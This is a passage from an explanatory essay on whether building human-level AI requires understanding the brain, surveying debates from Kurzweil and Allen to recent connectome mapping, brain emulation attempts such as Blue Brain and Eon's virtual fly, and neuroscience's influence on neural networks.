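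Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen did not appear to have read his book. He argued that technological progress is regular overall even though individual discoveries are not, just as physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas but not the path of a single molecule. He also argued that software was improving as well as hardware. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Better processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better methods for the remaining 43,000.

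The planning problem is good evidence that software can improve quickly when people know exactly what they want it to compute. Allen and Greaves were talking about a problem that nobody had yet been able to state, and it isn't clear that software would improve at the same rate there. The gas comparison is weaker. A gas contains so many molecules that their differences average out, but if AI depended on four or five great discoveries, their differences would average out very little.

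Kurzweil also argued that the genome was too small to describe so many individually designed circuits. He had earlier estimated that compressing its repetitions would shrink it from 800 million bytes to about 50 million, and said this limited how complicated the brain could be before it had any experience of the world. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) called this "profoundly problematic" and said Kurzweil did not understand how brains develop. A short genome can lead to a very complicated brain, because the growing cells interact with each other and their surroundings at every step.

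Both sides have a point, because they were talking about different things. A short recipe can produce a result that is very hard to understand, so the genome's short length doesn't make an adult brain much easier to understand. It is more encouraging for somebody who only wants a recipe that produces intelligence, though that recipe still has to be found, and the genome works only inside a living cell.

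Some of Kurzweil's allies thought he could skip this dispute. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning would let people simulate systems they did not understand. But Kurzweil rejected that plan, saying that researchers would need to understand how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect (Overcoming Bias, *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*). He and Allen therefore agreed that studying the brain was important, and their main disagreement was about how fast that study would go.

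Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would not speed up enough to explain human cognition any time soon. They were less right about AI, because within a few years neural networks were improving rapidly at speech, images and translation without the scientific account of cognition that Allen and Greaves had called for. It is harder to say whether the networks needed "Nobel-quality" ideas, although John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks done mostly in the 1980s.

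### Deutsch's missing philosophy

The physicist David Deutsch agreed that understanding had to come first but thought people were looking for it in the wrong place. In *Creative Blocks*, an essay in Aeon, Deutsch (2012) started from a principle of physics he had helped establish, that a universal computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as one likes. The brain is a physical object, so a program with human abilities must be possible, and he thought it absurd to doubt it.

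Deutsch also thought that the field had made no progress toward writing one. In his view, the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and nobody knows how it works. Most AI researchers assumed that a mind extracts theories from repeated experience. Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, thought that people guess at theories and then criticise them. For example, he had seen thousands of dates that began with "19" and no exceptions, yet he fully expected them to begin with "20" one day, because he knew how the calendar worked.

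Deutsch therefore called for a breakthrough in philosophy, not neuroscience. He said that only a single idea might be missing, though it would have to be one of the best anyone had ever had. He compared hoping to build such a machine without first understanding how it would work to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough.

The calendar example shows that people don't simply extend the pattern they have seen. It is weaker as an argument against learning from data, because a system that learns from text can also learn how calendars work. Deutsch could answer that the system gets the explanation from people rather than creating it. That distinction is reasonable, but he also argued that no list of behaviours could define creativity, so it's hard to say which achievement would persuade him that a machine was creative.

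### Is learning a human-like mind intractable?

Even if premise 3 is false because a search can replace understanding, the search still has to finish. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognition may be a kind of computation but claim to prove that nobody can feasibly produce a human-like machine by learning from data.

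They imagine an engineer who can draw as many error-free samples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program of limited length that gives human-like responses. The program only has to do better than random guessing by a margin that isn't vanishingly small. If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses would be human-like, for example, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time.

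The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast general method for the engineer's task could also be used to solve another problem that mathematicians have already shown to be NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, because the time needed to solve them grows very rapidly with their size. The paper concludes that there is no fast method for the engineer's task either, and that any supposedly human-like system that appears soon will be a "decoy".

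Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The hard problem in the reduction can produce nearly any pattern of situations and responses, including patterns that look nothing like human behaviour, but the engineer's method only has to work on data from people. A fast method might therefore learn human behaviour even if no fast method can learn every possible pattern.

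Guerzhoy wrote that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for how any real learning system finds some patterns easier than others. Either would be difficult. Computer scientists have seen a similar gap between proof and practice before. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training even a three-unit network is NP-hard in general, but engineers went on to train enormous networks because the data they cared about were not the worst possible case.

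Guerzhoy's objection is serious and leaves the claim of impossibility unproven, but it does not show that learning a human-like mind is easy. Human behaviour might still be hard to learn, and only a more specific argument or a successful machine could settle that.

### Lift has a number

The comparison with flight has a weakness that matters more than the Wrights' debt to birds. They could measure what they were trying to produce. In their day, engineers calculated lift in pounds as

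lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient,

where k was a constant for air pressure and the coefficient depended on the wing's shape and angle. Take a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour with a coefficient of 0.5. The accepted value of k was 0.005, which gives 300 pounds. The Wrights worked out that k was closer to 0.0033, which gives 198 pounds, not enough to carry a heavy glider and its pilot. A number like this tells an engineer that something is wrong and roughly how wrong it is.

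Intelligence has no agreed measure of this kind. The best-known proposal was Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Hayes and Ford complained that it cannot measure partial progress, because a machine that seems human in 90% of what it writes will almost always fail. The result also depends on how clever the judge is.

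In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence. It averages an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simple ones. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight of 2 to the power −K, so a 10-bit environment counts for about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. The definition is exact, but no procedure can find K in every case, so nobody can take measurements with it as the Wrights did with their wind tunnel.

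Ford (2019) suggested that the same laws of thought apply to people and machines, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing. If such laws exist, nobody has yet written them down in a form that lets an engineer calculate how intelligent a design will be.

Flight was also an easier goal because an aircraft doesn't have to do everything a bird can. Engineers count it as a success even though it can't land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea. Human-level AI has to cover the full range of intellectual work, so its builders can't choose only the convenient parts, though they can still reach the same results without copying how the brain does it.

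The lack of a measure of intelligence doesn't rule out human-level AI, because a search can use a score without defining intelligence. Evolution produced intelligence without measuring it. It favoured animals that left more offspring, and intelligence helped some of them do so. But an engineer who uses a substitute score can't be sure how close it will bring her to human-level intelligence.

### What language models show about the premise

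Large language models are the best test of premise 3 so far. Their makers trained them by scoring them on predicting text, and later on following instructions and solving problems. The makers had no theory of how the brain uses language, and no theory that explained in advance why this training would produce so many abilities. Researchers now study the finished networks to find out how they work, much as Carnot studied steam engines that were already running.

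This refutes the strong claim that people must understand the brain before they can build a machine with broad intellectual abilities. It does not by itself show that the same method will produce human-level AI. Someone could acknowledge everything language models can do and still think the remaining abilities require a theory.

Language models also fit the flight analogy less well than people often assume. Hayes and Ford advised engineers to stop imitating the natural example, but a language model begins by imitating a vast amount of human writing. Its makers didn't understand the brain, but they had a record of what brains had produced. Felin and Holweg argue that AI is therefore backward-looking, while people can form theories that go beyond the data. This objection is stronger against a model that only predicts text than against one that also learns by trying solutions and checking which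 ones work.

Scaling laws let AI developers estimate a model's average prediction error before they train it, but developers can't reliably infer from that error what the model will be able to do. They also have no equivalent of Carnot's formula for the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, so they can't calculate how far they are from human level or whether their method can reach it.

Ignorance of the brain therefore makes the date of human-level AI uncertain, but it doesn't show that the goal is impossible or even far away. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. Other inventors had been just as wrong by expecting flight too soon. Without a theory of what is missing, people can underestimate the remaining work as easily as overestimate it.

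## What is still unknown about the brain, and could it be copied anyway?

Since the 1990s neuroscientists have learned a great deal about the brain's parts, but much less about how those parts produce thought. Most of this progress came from better tools. In the 1990s researchers usually recorded from one or a few cells at a time with fine electrodes. Now they can use calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow when they are active, to film about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex. They can also use optogenetics, which puts light-sensitive proteins into chosen cells so that light can switch those cells on or off. This helps show what a cell causes, which recordings alone can't do.

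The new tools still leave large gaps. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that nobody had recorded at least 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a roundworm's neurons. The million neurons in the mouse recordings are only about 1% of those in a mouse's brain. Calcium imaging is also too slow to capture the individual signals of many cells.

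### Wiring

In the 1990s, *C. elegans* was the only animal with a connectome, a complete map of its neurons and the connections between them. This roundworm is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. John White and his colleagues published the map in 1986, after some fifteen years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons through printed microscope photographs with coloured pens. They also had to combine pictures of five different worms.

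The next adult animal was not mapped until 2024. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the whole brain of a female fruit fly. Software traced the neurons, and many researchers and volunteers corrected its mistakes. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published the results of the MICrONS project, which mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. Two larger fly maps followed in 2026, and both include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

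| What researchers mapped | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | about 300 | about 5,000 |
| Fruit-fly larva | 2023 | about 3,000 | about 500,000 |
| Brain of an adult female fly | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million |
| Brain and nerve cord of an adult fly | June 2026 | about 160,000 | – |
| Brain and nerve cord of an adult male fly | September 2026 | over 166,000 | over 300 million |

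The figures for the 2026 maps come from Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*, Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* and, for the last synapse count, The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. The synapse counts are hard to compare because teams count differently. Dorkenwald's team, for example, detected about 130 million synapses in the female brain but could assign only 54.5 million to pairs of neurons it had reconstructed.

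A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, rather than the 100 billion that 1990s writers assumed. This is roughly 600,000 times as many as the female fly has. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked only 104 of them.

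The data alone would be enormous. If each point in the image is a cube 10 nanometres across, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points. A human brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres, at two bytes per point, comes to

1.4 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 2 = 2.8 × 10²¹ bytes,

or about 2.8 billion one-terabyte disks. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish, but at $100 each a human's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the emulation report's authors, argues that new methods could map a whole mouse brain for $100 million in about five years. With 70 million neurons, that is less than $1.50 each. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust had expected up to 17 years of work, and between $7 billion and $21 billion for human checking alone. The new estimate is plausible as a projection, but nobody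 has mapped a mammal's brain at anything like that price.

### Which rule does the cortex use to learn?

Wiring maps have done little to settle how the cortex learns, which Bostrom had guessed researchers would know by 2012. Suppose someone reaches for a cup and misses to the left. Some connections in the brain pushed the arm left, some pushed it right, and most had no effect. Backpropagation would correct each connection separately. With a widely released chemical such as dopamine, every connection gets the same signal, which indicates only whether things went better or worse than expected.

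A network can learn from such a general signal by making random changes and keeping those that coincide with good results, but this is slow. In simple networks, the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections that vary at once, so learning with a billion connections would take about a million times as long as with a thousand. Neuroscientists therefore want to know whether each connection in the cortex gets its own correction and, if so, how that correction arrives.

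Neuroscientists know more about learning rules than they did when Bostrom wrote. Experiments in the late 1990s showed that a connection between two cells often gets stronger if the sending cell fires a few thousandths of a second before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires just after. In 2017 Katie Bittner and her colleagues found a quite different rule in the hippocampus of mice. A single strong electrical event in a cell could strengthen inputs that were active seconds before or after it. The brain evidently has several learning rules, and apparently more than the two or three Bostrom expected.

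The best direct evidence for individual corrections comes from an experiment that Valerio Francioni and his colleagues first reported in a 2023 preprint. They trained mice to turn a picture on a screen by changing the activity of a few neurons in their own cortex. Activity in one group of these neurons turned the picture toward its target, and activity in the other group turned it away. Signals in the neurons' outer branches differed between the groups, as one would expect if each neuron received a correction suited to its own effect on the picture.

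This makes something like backpropagation more plausible, since a signal broadcast to every cell would not distinguish the two groups. But the chosen cells controlled the picture directly, so the experiment did not show whether cells that act through many others also get suitable corrections. It is still unknown whether the cortex approximates backpropagation, but the question is much better defined than it was in 1998.

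### How does the brain store memories?

Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons. There is good evidence that they are stored in something physical and stable. When surgeons cool a patient's brain until its electrical activity stops, the patient still remembers their life afterwards. Since 2012, experimenters have been able to tag the neurons that are active while a mouse learns something, then make the mouse recall the memory by shining light on those neurons.

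These experiments identify cells that take part in a memory, but they don't show which changes in those cells hold the information. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive proof is still missing. Other candidates include changes in how easily a whole cell fires, in the insulation around its fibres and in the chemical marks on its DNA. The tiny spines on which many synapses sit can disappear when neurons get cold and reappear in the same places when they warm up, so something else must at least record where the spines belong.

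*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists on how the brain stores memories. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that connections and their strengths are the main basis of long-term memory. They agreed much less about what level of detail matters. When asked how likely it is that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some memories, they gave a median probability of 41%, but their answers clustered around 75% and 10%. Only about one in thirteen of the people contacted replied, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

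Even if synapses do store memories, nobody knows how to read those memories. Similarly, an engineer can know that a computer chip stores data as electric charge and still be unable to read a file because they don't know its format.

### How much structure is inborn?

The fly maps provide new evidence that some brain structure is inborn. Researchers compared the 2024 map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain and found that the numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agreed. Two flies with different lives are unlikely to have such similar wiring unless their genes specify much of it. The main exception was the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. Its principal neurons vary a lot between flies, and some of their connections look nearly random.

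This suggests that evolution specifies some circuits in detail and leaves others loose for learning to adjust. That fits Bostrom's hope that the learning parts of the brain start out fairly simple, but the evidence comes from a fly, which has no cortex, so it is weak evidence about people. In 2023, Zizhen Yao and her colleagues published an atlas of the mouse brain with more than 5,000 types of cell, and found much of the variety in evolutionarily older regions beneath the cortex. This also mildly supports Bostrom's view, although the number of types doesn't show how complicated the rules for connecting them are.

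Researchers don't yet know which features of the cortex are present before experience, or which of those features it needs in order to learn as it does. They can't tell from an adult connectome, because it mixes inborn wiring with the results of learning. They would need maps of many animals at different ages. Researchers have maps of the worm at five stages of development, but nothing comparable for a mammal.

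### What would complete data reveal?

Many neuroscientists hope that more data will let them answer these questions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that hope on a chip that people already understood, the MOS 6502 from early home computers. It has 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches. Enthusiasts had photographed a virtually identical chip and worked out every connection, so that a program could simulate each switch. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and then studied the chip as neuroscientists study brains.

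First they removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients or animals with brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that some of the games needed and others did not. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only by *Donkey Kong* is specialized for that game.

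They also found transistors that switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as cells in the visual cortex respond to features of a picture. None of the examples they picked out had any direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves, but these were by-products of the chip's work.

Other methods did a little better. A statistical test for whether activity in one region predicts activity in another found some real influences, but in *Pitfall* it missed one that any engineer would know about. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns found the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But nobody could have learned from these results that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out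 and fetches the next.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscience. Much of what the chip does depends on a game program stored outside it, whereas a brain stores what it has learned internally. Jonas and Kording also recorded only while the games were starting up, and they note that a task isolating a single operation might have made the results easier to interpret. Still, their data were far more complete and less noisy than any data from a brain, and the chip was much simpler. Researchers will probably not understand the brain by taking more measurements unless they also have better ideas about what to look for.

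But the wiring map was enough for a simulator to run the games, even though the methods of neuroscience could not explain the chip's behaviour. If the same is possible with a brain, someone could build a human-level machine without understanding thought.

### Copying a brain step by step

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from a simulation that only gives the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in her style, but if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would remember the holiday, or know that it had forgotten, because it would run the same internal processes as her brain.

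The procedure has six steps:

1. **Preserve the brain.** Chemicals lock its molecules in place, and deep cooling keeps it from decaying. One such method preserves the wiring of whole animal brains well, but it stops all activity and loses the electrical charges.
2. **Slice it.** Each slice is tens of nanometres thick. At 40 nanometres, a single millimetre of brain makes 25,000 slices.
3. **Photograph the slices.** Electron microscopes are sharp enough to show individual synapses. Newer methods swell the tissue with a polymer, so that ordinary light can show them too.
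4. **Trace the neurons.** Software follows each branch from slice to slice, and people fix the places where it has joined two cells or cut one in half.
5. **Model the cells.** Researchers write equations for how each type of cell responds to its inputs, how strongly its synapses act and how they change.
6. **Run the model.** A computer calculates the activity of every cell, and a real or simulated body supplies the senses and movement.

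The first four steps mainly need better engineering. Modeling the cells also requires understanding how they work, because the same wiring can produce different behavior. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 3, and the map shows five contacts from cell A and four from cell B. If both cells excite the neuron and each contact counts as 1, the total is 9 and it fires. If B inhibits it instead, the total is 5 − 4 = 1 and it stays silent. If B inhibits it but each of B's contacts is only half as strong, the total is 5 − 2 = 3 and it fires.

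Electron microscope images show where synapses are but not much about their strength. Software can often guess from a synapse's appearance which chemical the cell releases, and so whether the cell probably excites or inhibits others. But signals also spread outside synapses, and hormones and other chemicals change how whole circuits behave. The chip was easier because every transistor follows the same known rule.

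The model also needs a rule for learning. A copy with the right connection strengths but no way to change them might remember everything up to the moment of preservation but form no new long-term memories. Its builders would not need to know why the learning rule works, but they would have to describe it accurately, and which rule the cortex uses is still unknown.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Using fairly simple models, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes between 300,000 and 4 million operations a second for each neuron. If human neurons needed the same, simulating all 86 billion would take between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Bostrom's upper estimate from 1998, 10¹⁷, falls inside that range, and the largest supercomputers already exceed it. Memory and the speed of moving data between processors are now more serious limits.

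Bostrom said in The Conversation that emulation needs "no new deep theoretical breakthrough", though the procedure he described included models of each type of neuron. He was right that such models are different from a theory of thought. It is less clear that collecting more facts about cells will be enough. Recording every cell in a living human brain will be impossible for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to infer how cells behave from how they look after death. Nobody can do that reliably yet, and a general method might itself count as a breakthrough.

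### Forty years of trying to simulate a worm

The roundworm is the natural animal for testing whether a brain can be emulated from little more than its wiring map, because it has few neurons, a complete map and a transparent body. If the map were nearly enough, somebody should have emulated the worm long ago.

A volunteer project called OpenWorm began trying to simulate the worm in 2011. It built models of the worm's neurons, muscles and body, and its simulated worm could crawl. As of 2018, the simulated neurons could move the body but received no sensory signals back from it. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the tiny gates that control a cell's electricity, so the project filled the gaps with data from other species.

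BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added feedback from the body to the brain. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail, along with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical as real worms do. This is a considerable improvement, but the team checked its models of single cells against electrical recordings from only five neurons. It also used a computer search to find synapse strengths that made the network's activity resemble recordings, rather than measuring the strengths directly. Other sets of strengths might fit the recordings equally well but produce different behavior in situations the team didn't test.

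A real worm also learns which smells go with food, searches for food that has disappeared and sleeps. No simulation covers all of this, partly because the wiring map leaves out much of the signalling. In 2023 Francesco Randi and his colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because cells also release chemicals that act on neurons they don't touch. Worms have more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one kind of these chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

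Other researchers have tried to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings alone. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on data from 284 worms, and in 2024 reported useful predictions up to about 20 steps, or 14 seconds, ahead. Their error fell by a factor of 1.57 each time the data doubled. To predict nine times as far ahead, about two minutes, they would need the error to fall ninefold. That takes 4.9 doublings (1.57^4.9 ≈ 9), or about 30 times the data, which is roughly 8,400 worms. This assumes that the trend continues, and even then the model would predict activity without explaining it.

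Forty years after the worm's wiring was mapped, people can simulate some of its behaviours but have not emulated the worm. This doesn't show that emulation is impossible, because only a few researchers have worked on it and the tools for measuring how neurons affect each other in a living worm are fairly new. But it does show that making a working copy can require much more than a wiring map.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

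The best-known attempts to simulate a mammal's brain began before the necessary maps existed. Henry Markram started Blue Brain in 2005 and saw its planned 10,000-neuron column of rat cortex as a first step toward a whole brain. In 2009 he told an audience that building a human brain was possible within ten years.

The project announced in 2007 that it had finished its first column. The full peer-reviewed account, published in 2015, described a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. Markram's team had reconstructed the shapes of sample neurons, placed copies together in a computer, and used rules to decide where they would connect, rather than tracing the wiring of any one rat. The model reproduced several patterns of activity that other scientists had measured in brain slices, but it did not learn, see or control anything.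 Blue Brain achieved something close to its first aim, several years late, and ended in 2024 without simulating a whole mammal's brain in that detail.

Markram's larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, won European Union support in 2013. Its most famous goal was to simulate a human brain, and its backers expected it to cost more than a billion euros over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining that its aims were too narrow and its management was poor. The project changed its leadership the next year and put more effort into shared data and software. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain, after spending about 600 million euros. It did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain, a research platform and models that may help surgeons treat epilepsy.

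The Human Brain Project had some success in supporting neuroscience, but it failed to deliver on the promise that made it famous. It failed because, as its critics had said at the start, people did not know enough about the brain's wiring and cells to tell the computer what to simulate.

Faster computers have not removed this difficulty. In late 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* overstated the result by reporting that the simulation behaves like a real brain. The work, presented at a supercomputing conference, mainly showed that a computer can run a detailed model of that size. No one has mapped every connection in a mouse's cortex, so the model can't be a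 copy of one.

### A fly in a computer

In a peer-reviewed 2024 paper, Philip Shiu and his colleagues simulated the whole brain of a fruit fly from a real map, the first time this had been done for an animal with fairly complicated behaviour. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks the total, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses it has, and the chemical that a neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. All the neurons share the same threshold and timing, because nobody had measured these for each cell.

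When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which cells along the way should produce the same movement without sugar. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that tests on living flies confirmed some of the predictions and contradicted others. This is impressive for such a crude model and shows that wiring alone can carry a lot of information about inborn reactions. However, feeding and grooming are favourable cases because they depend on fairly direct paths from the senses to the muscles. The model also doesn't simulate hunger and can't learn.

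In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had uploaded a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon's new work was to connect the 2024 brain model and an existing model of fly vision to a simulated body made by other researchers.

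Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than the company's announcement. It explains that a few neurons in the brain model set such things as speed and direction, while separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. The virtual fly's visual system is connected but hardly affects what it does. The team also says the results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

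Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues soon showed why the walking is poor evidence. They connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained another network to translate between the two. The fly walked, even though roundworms have no legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that other scientists thought even a randomly wired network might pass such a test. Shiu partly agreed and said it was fair to call Eon's fly less than a full copy.

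Neither Brunton's preprint nor Eon's virtual fly has been published in a peer-reviewed journal, but her point applies to any such demonstration. A convincing test would compare the real wiring with scrambled wiring and check predictions about the effects of switching off particular cells. The 2024 model correctly predicted some of these effects, which makes it better evidence than the more lifelike video.

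Researchers keep making larger promises. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model trained to predict brain activity could help medicine without being a copy of anyone's brain.

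The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed in 2024 expected emulation to take much longer, with median estimates of about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Nobody has a track record of forecasting this well, and cheaper mapping could bring emulation sooner, but the delay in emulating the worm makes Eon's two-year timeline for a mouse very hard to believe. Bostrom thought that work toward emulation would probably teach programmers enough about the brain to build a different kind of AI before anyone finished a faithful human copy.

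## Has AI advanced by borrowing from brain research?

Engineers can use what neuroscientists have learned without a full account of the brain. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that engineers had been doing so all along, often without acknowledging it. The four, who all worked at DeepMind and had done research on the brain, argued that very few of the possible designs for an intelligent machine would work, so it makes sense to study the brain, the one example that does.

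Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, reviewed much of the same history but concluded that AI researchers had taken loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas had mostly flowed from AI and mathematics into neuroscience.

They disagree partly because Hassabis and his colleagues count psychology as neuroscience. Under their definition, teaching a dog to expect food is brain research even if nobody studies the dog's brain. That definition is too broad for deciding whether AI needs knowledge of the brain, so it matters whether a method came from studying brains, studying behaviour or doing mathematics.

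### The artificial neuron

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, who studied the nervous system, and Walter Pitts, a logician, published a mathematical model of a nerve cell. The model cell adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If it has two inputs worth 1 each, a threshold of 2 makes it compute "and", because it fires only when both are on, while a threshold of 1 makes it compute "or", because either is enough. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network of similar units that learned by adjusting its connections when it made mistakes.

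Neural networks are the clearest case of AI borrowing from neuroscience. McCulloch and Pitts were trying to explain the brain, and they started from what physiologists knew about neurons, such as that a neuron either fires or doesn't. But that borrowing is old, and engineers used only a little of what people now know about neurons. The vision researcher Shimon Ullman describes today's networks as a "highly reductionist" way of modelling the brain's circuits.

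Most units in modern networks don't fire. One common type outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?*, present the switch to this unit as engineering replacing biology, because the older S-shaped curve was meant to imitate neurons. But a 2011 paper that helped make the newer unit popular also called it a better model of real neurons. The same equation has been described both ways, which is a reason to be careful with claims about inspiration.

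### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network checks for the same small pattern, such as an edge, everywhere in an image, and its later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, a detector for one such pattern that covers 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights and fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. If the network uses the same weights in every position, it has to learn only 25. With a separate detector for each position, it would have to learn 14,400.

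David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. In 1959 they described "simple" cells, which respond to a particular arrangement of light and dark at one place in the animal's view. They later described "complex" cells, which respond to a line at a certain angle anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network called the neocognitron, with alternating layers modelled on these two types. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989, and it learned to read handwritten digits.

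Gershman accepts this history but points out that the cat's cells were not copies of each other. They responded to areas of various shapes, between 4 and 10 degrees across, and some responded to only one eye while others responded to both. The assumption that every detector is identical, which made so many weights unnecessary, therefore contradicted the data from the beginning.

He is right about the details, but he may undervalue the rest. Engineers could have got the shared detector from signal processing, where people routinely slid one filter along a whole signal. It is less obvious where Fukushima would have got his alternating layers without Hubel and Wiesel. Convolutional networks are probably the best example of a specific discovery about the brain leading to a successful AI method.

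### Backpropagation

Backpropagation came from calculus. By the early 1960s engineers were using a similar calculation to plan the paths of rockets. In 1970 a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, published the general method for computer programs without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 thesis, and later said he had been trying to express mathematically Freud's ideas about the flow of psychic energy.

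David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986. Hassabis and colleagues stress that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to see what it meant for AI. This is fair, since Rumelhart was a psychologist, but backpropagation was not a discovery about brains. Chen and colleagues say it had no earlier basis in neurobiology, and Crick objected that the brain could hardly be using it. Since then the influence has run mainly from AI to neuroscience. Researchers look for something like backpropagation in the cortex largely because it works so well in machines.

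### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose a backgammon program thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, and one move later it thinks it has a 70% chance. It can already learn from this, without waiting for the end of the game, by raising its estimate for the earlier position. This is temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form, the program corrects itself using

error = reward + new prediction − old prediction.

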